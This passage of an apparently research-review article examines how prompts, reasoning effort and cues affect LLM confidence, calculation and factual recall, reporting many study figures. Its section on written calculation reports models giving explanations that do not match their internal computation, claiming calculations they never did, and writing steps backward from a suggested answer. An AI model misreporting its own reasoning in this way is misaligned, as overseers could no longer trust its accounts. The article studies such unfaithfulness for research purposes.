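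| Full prompt; "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Token confidence in the same answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the full "best guess" prompt. It was lower than the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and higher than it in all 20 after the full prompt. A researcher could therefore call the same model underconfident or overconfident about the same answers, depending on the prompt.

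The rise in AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757 means that the ranking of the answers by token confidence changed too. After the bare question, token confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated probabilities, which Kim and Kang held fixed, had an AUROC of 0.702. They therefore look better than token confidence if a researcher reads the tokens after the bare question, but worse after the full prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the choice of context clearly reversed which measure ranked the answers better.

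The instruction to give a short best guess accounts for more of the change than any other part of the prompt. Adding it raised the AUROC by 0.109 when the reply started with "Guess:" and by 0.173 when it started with "Answer:". Asking for a probability left the AUROC almost unchanged but raised the average confidence from 0.663 to 0.732. Kim and Kang don't assign each part a share of the total change because the size of each effect depends on what else is in the prompt.

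The word "guess" may have had little effect. The instruction also told the model to write only the answer and to keep it short. After a bare question, a model might well begin with "The capital of Germany is", so "Berlin" is an unlikely first word even if the model is very likely to give that answer. Token confidence would then partly measure how likely the model is to skip those opening words, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. That would explain both the low average and the poor ranking.

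Two of Kim and Kang's other results fit this explanation. With the short-answer instruction in place, starting the reply with "Guess:" instead of "Answer:" only changed average confidence from 0.562 to 0.582 and the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.719. They also ran a multiple-choice version in which even the plain prompt asked for a single letter. Switching to the guess-and-probability prompt then changed the difference in ECE between the two measures by at most 0.057 in four of the five models, compared with an average of 0.287 in the main experiment. In the fifth model, Qwen3.5-9B, the change was 0.148 on one question set and 0.343 on the other. The study did not test a free-text prompt that requires a short answer without calling it a guess.

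Part of the rise also comes from an advantage the original answers had under the full prompt, because the models wrote them under that prompt by always choosing the most probable next token. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, which the models gave to the short-answer instruction. The original answers had a token confidence 0.187 higher than the second set after the full prompt, and almost the same confidence after the bare question. But the second set also had a better AUROC after the full prompt than after the bare question (0.730 against 0.573), so the advantage doesn't explain the whole effect.

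The two sets also give some evidence on whether the instruction changes which answer the model gives. Both prompts asked for a best guess and differed mainly in the request for a probability and the layout of the reply, but the answers differed in 59.5% of cases. That figure counts any difference in the text, including spelling and formatting, so the share of questions on which the answers differed in substance is probably much smaller.

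The shift from the bare question to the full prompt was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in the versions of the five original models without instruction tuning, and their AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. Instruction tuning may be why token confidence responds so strongly to the request, but three of the untuned models failed to follow the required format so often that most of their replies were unusable. Kim and Kang didn't test closed models or models that reason before answering.

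Verbalized confidence had its own problems. Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the model's reply and let it add only the probability. On average, the models gave a correct answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of these pairs they gave the correct answer less. They also gave the same correct answer 0.114 more confidence in its standard form than under another accepted name.

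Software that abstains when confidence is low needs a threshold based on tests with the prompt it will use. If it withholds any answer with a token confidence below 0.5, it will probably withhold most answers after a bare question and far fewer after the "best guess" prompt, even though the answers are the same.

### Told to use only the supplied facts

Unlike an instruction to guess, some instructions restrict when a model should answer. Companies often tell a model to answer using only retrieved documents or database entries. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tests what happens when that instruction stays in the prompt but the facts are missing. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 125 questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. In place of the facts, the prompt said that none were available.

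Canedo scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the right answer (precision, $P$) with the share of the right answer's words that appear in the reply (recall, $R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the right answer is "South Korea" and the model writes "Republic of South Korea", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

The models averaged an F1 score of 0.035 when told to use only the provided facts, and 0.299 on the same questions without that instruction. A reworded version of the instruction gave 0.019, so the result doesn't depend on one phrase. The models still had the knowledge behind the higher score. But F1 gives no credit for declining to answer, so a model that correctly replies that it has no facts to go on scores zero, as it would on an exam with a threshold of 0.

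The two prompts also differed in format, since the strict one required a fixed layout with a list of evidence. Canedo's introduction attributes the 0.299 to a "permissive" prompt, which invites the model to combine the supplied facts with its own knowledge, but later sections explain that it came from a third prompt, which told the model to answer to the best of its knowledge. The gap is so large that the restriction probably accounts for most of it, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

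Canedo first misread this gap as an effect of the facts. The original comparison gave the models facts together with the strict instruction, and removed both for the baseline. Supplying facts seemed to lower F1 by 0.082 on questions that require linking three facts and by 0.338 on those that require four. Canedo retracted that finding after giving the strict instruction both with and without the facts. The facts then raised F1 by 0.268 and 0.147 respectively, though the four-fact result comes from only 12 questions and could be due to chance.

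How the strict instruction affects performance when the supplied facts are correct remains unknown. On the same replies, the instruction lowered F1 by 0.045 or raised it by 0.039, depending on how the scoring software extracted answers from the free text.

Canedo also gave the models facts that belonged to a different question. F1 was 0.005 with the strict prompt and 0.231 with the permissive one. Under the permissive prompt, F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could answer without any facts and 0.006 on those they couldn't, so the correct answers came almost entirely from stored knowledge, which the strict prompt prohibited them from using.

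## What changes when a model is told to calculate or reason first?

Telling a model to calculate usually makes it write more before it answers, and the answer then depends on what it has written. For example, a model might be asked how likely a person who tests positive for a disease is to have it. Suppose 10% of people have the disease, and the test is positive for 90% of them (the hit rate) and for 10% of everyone else (the false positive rate).

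People often answer with something near 90%, because they neglect the base rate, which is the share of people who have the disease in the first place. The right answer is 50%. Out of 1,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. The other 900 don't have it, but 90 of them test positive too. So 90 of the 180 positive results are correct. In probabilities, this is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{positive}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.09}{0.18} = 0.5$$

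A model that has to reply with a single number must calculate the answer before it writes anything, for example 50 from 10, 90 and 10. If it can't, it may repeat a number from the question. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave problems of this kind to Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. Of its 32 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, 14 were within a point of one of the percentages in the text.

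If the model first writes "100 people have the disease, and 90 of them test positive", it then only has to take 10% of 900, add, and divide. A written line can also name the rule to apply, or help the model recall a related fact, as *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found for simple factual questions.

Written steps can also carry a mistake through to the answer. If the model writes that 9 healthy people test positive instead of 90, correct arithmetic from there gives 90/99, or 91%. Suppose each step is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself. The probability that all $n$ steps are right is $q^n$. With $q = 0.99$, that is 0.90 for ten steps and 0.37 for a hundred. Real models do correct themselves, so this estimate is too pessimistic. Still, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues that uses a similar build-up of errors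 to explain why accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

The steps don't always contribute much to the answer, either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracked a model's chance of reaching the right answer after each step it wrote. Without thinking, this chance was high from the first step in 24% of responses, and thinking raised that share to 61%. In those responses, the later steps could improve the chance only slightly.

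### Instructions, thinking modes and effort settings

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved models' results on many tests, though often by less than a prompt written for the particular task. Models at the time often answered immediately unless told otherwise, so the added sentence greatly changed what they wrote.

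A thinking mode comes from training instead. In "hybrid" models, a marker in the prompt turns on or off the thinking section before the answer. Training can also shift a model's usual style of answering without adding a separate mode. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, trained two small models to prefer either deliberate or intuitive answers to 2,000 questions, with the two kinds of answer matched for length. The versions trained on deliberate answers did better at arithmetic and manipulating symbols, and those trained on intuitive answers did better at common-sense questions.

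The same effort label can mean different things for different models. For some, "low" is a setting the developer defines. For others, it is a limit researchers impose on the number of thinking tokens, and a model that reaches the limit may not answer.

Telling a model not to think may not remove the thinking section, as with Claude Fable 5.2. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites several studies in which models ignored an instruction to answer directly. Some models resumed thinking after researchers had given them the correct answer.

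Turning thinking off in the settings may not stop a model from reasoning in writing, because it can work through the problem in the answer itself. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that, with thinking on, Qwen3-8B got 63% of a set of competition mathematics problems right and wrote 11,394 tokens on average. With thinking off, it got 24% right but still wrote 4,062 tokens, far more than an answer needs. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used a prompt that skipped the thinking section and counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. With enough attempts, models matched or beat their results with thinking and used far fewer tokens. That measure suits problems where software can check each attempt, but it is less relevant to a user who asks once.

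To prevent written steps, a researcher also has to restrict the reply to the answer alone. Jhang's first experiment, which included the 10%, 90% and 10% problem, didn't do this. Jhang told models to "answer directly" but fixed the format of only the last line, so a model could write out the whole calculation above it. All six model configurations, including Qwen3-8B with thinking off, did so well that Jhang couldn't use the problems to test for base-rate neglect. In a later experiment, the same Qwen model had to give one-line answers to base-rate problems told as short stories, and it was off by 37 percentage points on average. Jhang attributes the difference to the stories, which hide the numbers in prose, but being able to write out the calculation may have mattered as much.

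A model can still compute within its layers when its reply is strictly limited. *Cognitive reflection* problems, which have a tempting wrong answer, test how much this computation can achieve. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested ChatGPT models on such problems with instructions to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation. The models did worse than when they could write out their reasoning, but still solved most of the problems.

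### Arithmetic on problems with known answers

Jhang later compared four requests on problems with exact answers, using four models that didn't think first: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark X2.6. Some were base-rate problems. Others came in pairs that stated the same facts as success rates or as failure rates. For example, suppose 60% of people are in a group with a 55% success rate and 40% are in one with a 25% success rate. The overall success rate is $0.6 \times 55 + 0.4 \times 25 = 43\%$. The other version gives the groups' failure rates, 45% and 75%, but still asks for the overall success rate. A model that averages the failure rates without converting the result will answer 57%, which is 14 points away from its answer to the first version.

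The models gave a single estimate, worked through the arithmetic first, listed five candidate estimates, or listed five candidates with a weight for each. Jhang averaged the candidates to get one answer. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Request | Error on base-rate problems | Error on paired problems | Gap between paired versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
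| Arithmetic first | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five candidates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five weighted candidates | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Arithmetic nearly eliminated the errors. Asking for weights as well as candidates raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points compared with asking for candidates alone. Replacing the weighted average with a plain average of the same five numbers changed the results by less than 0.1 points, so the request for weights must have changed which candidates the models wrote. One possible reason is that a calculation has only one right answer, while a request for five weighted estimates suggests that several answers are plausible. Jhang's experiments don't test this explanation.

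Weighted candidates lowered the error on the paired problems from 7.89 to 2.13 points compared with single estimates. But only Gemma's error fell substantially, by 31.5 points, while the error across the other three models rose by an average of 2.8 points.

Steps that look like reasoning don't help if they leave out the calculation. In an exploratory experiment, Jhang made models fill in exactly three lines: a starting estimate, a shift for the evidence and a final estimate. For the medical test, the right lines would be 10, +40 and 50. A model can't know that the shift is 40 unless it has already worked out that the answer is 50, so the hard part still has to happen in one pass. Compared with a single estimate, this layout raised the error on base-rate problems from 11.1 to 15.4 points in Gemma, from 15.7 to 25.4 in GPT-4o-mini and from 26.2 to 27.5 in Qwen3-8B. It lowered the error from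 24.1 to 16.7 in Nemotron. (Most of these answers were on unusual scales, such as 0 to 13, which may have made all the errors larger.)

The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b did the same exploratory problems at low reasoning effort, and its average error was below half a point whichever layout the prompt asked for. It presumably did the calculation in its thinking, so the layout affected only the final report. In 4 of its 70 three-line replies, though, it stopped mid-calculation without giving the final estimate.

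Jhang worked alone, wrote small sets of problems (12 base-rate scenarios and 8 pairs for the four-way comparison) and accessed the models through different interfaces. In the first experiment, some models ran through command-line tools whose system prompts Jhang couldn't fully see. This makes comparisons between models or experiments less reliable. It matters less for the table, where the same four models answered the same problems under every request. Jhang also registered the plan for that comparison in advance.

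Extra effort also helps when the prompt states everything the model needs but the calculation is long. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on chains of statements that each placed one thing in front of or behind another. At medium and high effort, the model was almost perfect on chains of up to 1,024 statements. At low effort, its answers to two equivalent versions of a 1,024-statement problem matched only 78% of the time. When the chains were twice as long, the model at high effort got 94% of the original problems right but only 65% of the equivalent versions.

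### When the missing input is a fact

Suppose the question about the medical test leaves out how common the disease is, and the model has to supply the figure. If the true figure is 10% but the model uses 2%, the correct calculation gives

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 0.16$$

instead of 0.5. Checking the arithmetic again won't reveal the mistake, because the arithmetic is right.

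In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions that depend mainly on such missing facts. The questions covered personality, health and the labour market, including what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data and chose statistics that aren't published in that form, so a model couldn't just recall them. Nine of the models answered at different levels of reasoning effort. The other two, which don't reason before answering, served as controls.

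The table gives the median error for six of the nine, as a percentage of the true value. If the true value is 40 and the model's answer is 30, the error is 25%. The brackets show the share of questions that got no usable answer.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.9 (21.5) | not tested | 20.9 (0.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6 (1.8) | 22.9 (1.5) | 22.9 (1.8) |
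| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 5.9 (88.8) | 25.7 (14.5) | 24.2 (0.0) |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6 (16.8) | 39.0 (12.0) | 37.3 (13.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6 (11.5) | 88.6 (11.5) | 82.4 (10.2) |
| GPT-5-nano | 88.8 (23.0) | 82.7 (13.8) | 77.8 (14.2) |

DeepSeek-Reasoner seems to do best at low effort, but it answered only about 45 of the 400 questions at that setting. Low effort meant a limit of 2,000 thinking tokens, which the model usually used up before it could answer. The questions it did answer were probably easier than average. The same problem affects Gemini 3 Pro, which answered every question at high effort but only about four-fifths at low effort.

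Across all nine models, error size had almost no correlation with reasoning effort (−0.013), but the results differed by developer. All three of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5-mini, made smaller errors at each higher effort level. They also left fewer questions unanswered at medium and high effort than at low, so dropping hard questions can't explain the improvement. But GPT-4.1, a control that did no thinking, had a median error of 38.7%, almost the same as GPT-5.2's at high effort.

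Thinking longer didn't make the models' stated uncertainty more accurate either. Each estimate came with a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges did so only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. At higher effort the ranges were wider relative to the estimates, but they weren't significantly more likely to contain the true value.

The models' mistakes on the American health survey suggest they lacked the facts. Their median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40.3%. In a small extra test, web search improved only about 40% of the estimates and made the overall results worse. This may be because searching for an unpublished statistic turns up similar figures for different groups or years.

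More thinking also helps little when the information a model lacks is in an image. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave models 85 visual tasks. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to the highest level multiplied the cost per task nearly a hundredfold but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, or about seven more tasks. The study attributes the failures to the models not extracting the right details from the image.

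The division between given inputs and missing facts isn't strict, because a model that can't recall a statistic may be able to calculate it from facts it remembers better. For example, it could calculate the length of George III's reign from its start and end dates. This kind of calculation could be why effort helped GPT-5.2, but the result won't be reliable if the model misremembers the facts it starts from.

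### Tasks on which reasoning can hurt

Before thinking modes became common, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks on which written reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested models with and without written reasoning on six kinds of task that people do worse when they think in words. Written reasoning greatly lowered the models' accuracy on three of them.

One of these used artificial grammars, which are hidden rules for stringing letters together. The model saw 15 strings that followed the rules and had to decide whether a new string did too. Half of the new strings had one wrong letter, so chance was 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 70.7% to 62.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and models can pick up such patterns without being able to describe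 them, and that trying to state the rule leads them to a worse one.

Their largest figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o. They couldn't turn off o1-preview's built-in reasoning, so they used GPT-4o as the version without it. The comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the two models.

The other three kinds of task didn't show a consistent drop. One was the question about tilting glasses, which people answer better when they imagine the tilt. The models answered it about equally well with and without written steps. Liu and colleagues think this is because models lack the experience of movement that people draw on when they imagine pouring.

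Tests of newer reasoning models also show mixed results, often within one study. *CaveBench* (2026) asked models six-step questions that required them to infer physical facts from images. When effort went from low to high, the share of questions answered entirely correctly rose from 59.5% to 74.0% for Sol but fell from 15.5% to 8.0% for Gemini. Sol's results also varied by topic. Its score rose from 4 to 10 out of 10 on driven pendulums and fell from 7 to 5 out of 10 on stress patterns in transparent materials, though a change of two questions could easily be chance.

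*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intentions, where the literal reading is wrong, but hurt on some trick questions where the model's first answer had been right. In *MemoReason* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on questions about real facts rose by 3.5 points when reasoning effort went from low to medium, then fell by 1.6 points at high effort.

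Studies often find that longer thinking goes with wrong answers, but this alone doesn't show that the thinking caused the errors, since hard questions lead to both. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) has better evidence because it directly limited the number of thinking tokens. This reduced failures on questions about what characters in a story believe.

Reasoning may not help a model ignore irrelevant information either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant passage to questions from a graduate economics exam and tested 38 models. The models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the passage lowered their accuracy as much as it did for models with no reasoning mode.

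### What the written calculation reveals

A model's account of its calculation can differ from the calculation it carried out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Two paths ran in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92 and the other worked out that its last digit was 5, which together gave 95.

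When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them in a single pass. The tracing method captures only part of the computation, even for short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artifact. The finding also comes from a small, older model and one simple kind of problem.

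Unlike an explanation given afterwards, the steps a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, and sometimes they do. When the same model needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched an intermediate step that the researchers could see inside it. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. If the prompt suggested an answer, it could work backwards and write steps that led there. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found something similar in Qwen3-1.7B. At least one written step usually changed the model's chance of reaching the right answer when the prompt had no cue, but usually none did when it had one.

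So a model can end its reply with "90/180 = 50%" without having got 50% by dividing. This medical test problem may have been in its training data, since 10%, 90% and 10% are common numbers for a textbook example. Changing the numbers helps test this. With a prevalence of 12%, a hit rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 7%, the answer is about 62%, which a model is much less likely to have memorised. A researcher can also test whether the answer depends on a particular line by altering that line and letting the model continue from there. If the researcher changes the 90 false positives to 9 and the model answers 91%, it used that line. If it still answers 50%, it either ignored the line or corrected the mistake.

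## How can failed recall be told apart from missing knowledge?

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. To tell which, researchers give the model a hint, such as a passage from the source, the start of the answer, or a list of possible answers, and see whether it then answers correctly. Any of these hints can also give the answer away, and then a correct reply is only weak evidence that the model had stored the fact.

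*Encoding* here means that a fact is present in the model's parameters, which is tested by checking whether the model produces it when given a strongly supportive context. *Recall* means producing an encoded fact in answer to an ordinary question.

### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues used an automated process to extract 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and write ten questions about each. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

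Two of the ten questions test encoding. One gives the model the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and lets it continue. The other gives the same passage but ends by asking for the bassist's name. Thinking is off for both, so the model can't work out the answer in writing.

Four more questions don't include the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in formal wording and one in casual wording. The other two are "reverse" questions, which name the bassist and ask for the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

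Thirteen models answered each question eight times with thinking and eight without. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two questions with the passage, and as known if it passes all four of the plain questions. This gives five "knowledge profiles", and the table shows the percentage of facts with each profile in four of the models.

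| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

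Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall about 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. (The 25 to 33% quoted earlier comes from the study's introduction.) With thinking, both models recalled more than half of these facts, and all the models trained to think recalled between 40 and 65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without it.

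In the Gemma 3 family, the larger model had far fewer encoding failures but more recall failures. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, now limits how accurately the best models answer factual questions.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rules?

It is much easier to pass either of two questions than to pass all four. Suppose a model passes every question with probability 0.9, whether or not it sees the passage, and its results on different questions are independent. It will pass at least one of the two encoding questions with probability

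$$1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$$

and all four plain questions with probability

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

This model would seem to encode 99% of the facts but recall only 66%, even though the passage didn't help it at all. GPT-5's real figures are similar, at 95% and 62%.

Results on different questions about the same fact are not fully independent, since a model that can name the bassist in reply to a formal question can probably do so in reply to a casual one. If a model always passed or failed all the questions about a fact together, the rules would create no gap. GPT-5 seems to be closer to independence, at least between direct and reverse questions. Of the facts it had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. If the two were independent, it would have passed all four questions for 61% of these facts, and it actually did so for about 65%.

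The reverse questions account for much of the failed recall. GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of its encoded facts under the full rule, but 17% when only the direct questions count. The encoding test never asks reverse questions, because the passage usually contains their answers.

The rules could also exaggerate the effect of a fact's popularity. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, a gap of 5 points. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3%, a gap of 21 points. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models store rare facts but struggle to retrieve them. But suppose the model passes any question about a popular fact with probability 0.96 and any question about a rare one with probability 0.89. That 7-point difference becomes a 1-point gap under the "either" rule (99.8% and 98.8%)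 and a 22-point gap under the "all four" rule (85% and 63%).

The study's robustness checks don't settle this, because none of them applied the same scoring rule to the encoding questions and the direct questions, for example by requiring a pass on both questions of each type. The main conclusions did hold when the researchers raised the pass mark as high as 99% and when they changed how they handled unclear answers. A second grading model's grades matched the first's on 98.2% of a sample of answers.

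The researchers also ran 104 tests comparing formal and casual wording and found no significant difference in any of them. This suggests that rewording a plain factual question has little effect on a model's overall score. It doesn't show that the model recalls the same facts with both wordings, because it could fail on a different tenth of the facts with each and still have equal pass rates.

### Evidence that avoids the mismatch

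The benefit of thinking is better evidence, because a fact has to pass the same four plain questions with or without thinking. Thinking made the models trained to think more consistently right across the eight attempts, so Calderon and colleagues rule out, for those models, the explanation that thinking just makes answers more varied and some happen to be right. The Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, became less consistent.

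Another possibility is that the model infers the answer. When asked where Oasis played their first show, it might write that the band came from Manchester and then name a well-known Manchester club. Calderon and colleagues think this is rare, partly because their facts don't require several steps. They also point out that, with thinking, the model produced 40 to 65% of the encoded facts it didn't know directly, but only 5 to 20% of the facts it hadn't encoded.

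That comparison is not decisive, partly because the percentages for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rest on few cases. GPT-5 failed to encode only about 100 of the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro only about 40. The facts they missed are also likely to be the hardest ones. When a model can almost answer a question about a fact, it will often pass the encoding question and will also need only a little thinking to get the answer.

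The multiple-choice questions also avoid the mismatch, because the study applied the same rule to both formats. When the models had to produce the answer, nearly all of them did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. When they had four options to choose from, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Random guessing can't explain this, because a model that guesses among four options gets more than half of eight attempts right only about 3% of the time. The wrong options may have been easier to eliminate in the reverse questions, but the result still suggests that models often store a link they can't use to produce the answer.

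### Can the passage give the answer away?

The passages in the encoding questions have a median length of 100 words, which is enough context for a good guess. Calderon and colleagues had a model screen out items that were too easy. For example, they instructed it to reject a passage that gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz and stops just before "Iran".

Other examples in the screening instructions are more doubtful. One example labelled suitable describes an American country singer, mentions that sixteen of his singles have charted, and stops before the name of the chart, "Hot Country Songs". A model that had never encountered the singer could complete that sentence. A separate, later check for difficulty may have removed such items, but it also relied on a model's judgement.

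Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, got only 14% of the facts right on the same passages, even under the lenient "either" rule, so simple word patterns don't give most of the answers away. But a much stronger model may be better at guessing. Passages about invented people, or about events after the model's training, would show how often it can complete a sentence without having stored the fact.

### Supplying the start of the answer

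Sok and colleagues gave models much less help, starting the reply with only the first token of the right answer. This corrected a fifth to a half of the models' errors. The researchers compare this with the "tip of the tongue" state, in which a person can't produce a word they know until someone supplies its first sound.

The token also carries information about the answer. Someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may say "Paris" without having known it. Sok and colleagues excluded one-token answers, because the cue would then be the whole answer. When they used a random token instead, accuracy fell in every model. In tests on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, while a generic opening phrase made no difference. These controls show that the content of the cue matters, but not whether the correct token helps a model recall an answer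 it knows or guess one it doesn't.

A further control pairs questions that have the same type of answer, such as the 1900 host (Paris) and the 1908 host (London). The model answers each question with both beginnings, so each beginning is right for one question and wrong for the other. Sok and colleagues matched the pairs so that the model had given the two beginnings similar probabilities, and used only questions for which the right beginning wasn't among the model's likely choices. If the cue were only a clue to the answer, the model should continue from either beginning with equal confidence.

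The models changed their answers about equally often after a right or a wrong beginning. But they continued more confidently from the right one on 60 to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. ("Confidently" means that the probabilities for the following tokens were more concentrated.)

The preference for the right beginning is stronger when the model can complete the answer. Given the right beginning, Llama 3.1 8B answered 30.1% of these questions exactly correctly. When the researchers kept whichever continuation the model was more confident in, 25.3% of the answers were correct. The wrong beginning almost never led to a correct answer, so the model must have preferred the right beginning in about 84% of the cases where it could finish the answer. The same calculation gives 75 to 83% for the other three models in this test.

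This is good evidence that the model has stored some link between the question and the answer, but the link may be vague. The beginning of a French name may fit a question about a French painter better than the beginning of a Spanish name does, even if the model doesn't know which painter it is. The preference remained when answer types were matched more finely in Llama 3.1 8B, the only model given this extra test.

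Sok and colleagues also checked whether models could reach the same answers without a cue. They let Llama 3.1 reason through each question 16 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The 8B model solved 77% of the questions that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%.

The study treats a correct answer in any of these 16 attempts as a sign of encoding. It attributes this criterion to Calderon and colleagues, but they test encoding without letting the model think first and require a majority of correct answers. A model that guesses correctly only 5% of the time would meet the study's criterion with probability $1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$.

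The models could rarely find the right beginning of an answer without help. When Llama 3.1 8B started its answer with each of 36 different characters, at least one led to a correct answer on about two-thirds of the questions. But its confidence was usually higher for the answer it would have given anyway, so choosing by confidence improved accuracy only a little. It could often pick the right beginning from two options, but not when one of them was its own wrong answer.

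### Does instruction tuning make facts harder to recall?

The experiments described so far keep a model's parameters the same and change the help it gets. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) instead compared a base model, trained only to predict text, with its instruction-tuned version, which has different parameters. They did this for a competition in which models had to supply facts such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.6836 by completing text, and the tuned version scored 0.5681 through its chat interface. They call this loss an "instruction tax".

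These scores come from two different systems. The base model received a few completed sentences, such as one giving the area of Lake Victoria, followed by an unfinished sentence about the target lake. It completed each unfinished sentence 64 to 256 times, and the system kept answers that recurred often enough. The tuned model received questions with hints on how to approach them, then judged each proposed answer with a "yes" or "no", and a statistical model combined these judgements with other signals. The difference of about 0.116 could therefore come from the parameters, the prompts or the method of choosing answers.

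To isolate the effect of the parameters, Khalil and Mourad also ran the text-completion system on both versions of four models, keeping everything else the same. The tuned version scored 0.085 lower for Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B, 0.016 lower for Mistral Nemo, and the same for Gemma 2 27B. So about three-quarters of the original difference remains for Gemma 3 27B, but the effect seems to depend on how the developer tuned the model.

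A tuned model might do badly at completing text simply because its training prepared it for chat. A smaller test on the areas of 100 places counts against this explanation. The base version of Gemma 3 27B was right 88% of the time. The tuned version was right 59% of the time through chat and 58% by completing the same kind of text. (These figures are slightly too high, because each uses the wording that worked best on those 100 places.)

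Khalil and Mourad infer that the tuned model "forgot" facts, because the right answer appeared at least once among its 8 to 12 samples for only 69% of the places, down from 95%. But tuning can also make a model's answers less varied, as Ansari found with random numbers, and a model that keeps repeating one answer has fewer chances to give the right one. Reduced variety can't be the whole explanation, since the model's most common answer was also wrong more often. Still, the tuned model may have kept the facts and become less likely to produce them. A test with supportive passages, like the one Calderon and colleagues used, could distinguish lost facts from failed recall.

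The competition score doesn't measure recall alone, either. Nearly 20% of the questions have no answer, such as where a living person died, and a model gets full marks on those for abstaining.

### Ranking answers from the model's internal states

A model might also hold information that no prompt brings out. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in the numbers that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compute while processing a question and a proposed answer. They call knowledge "hidden" if these internal numbers separate right answers from wrong ones better than any score based on the model's output probabilities.

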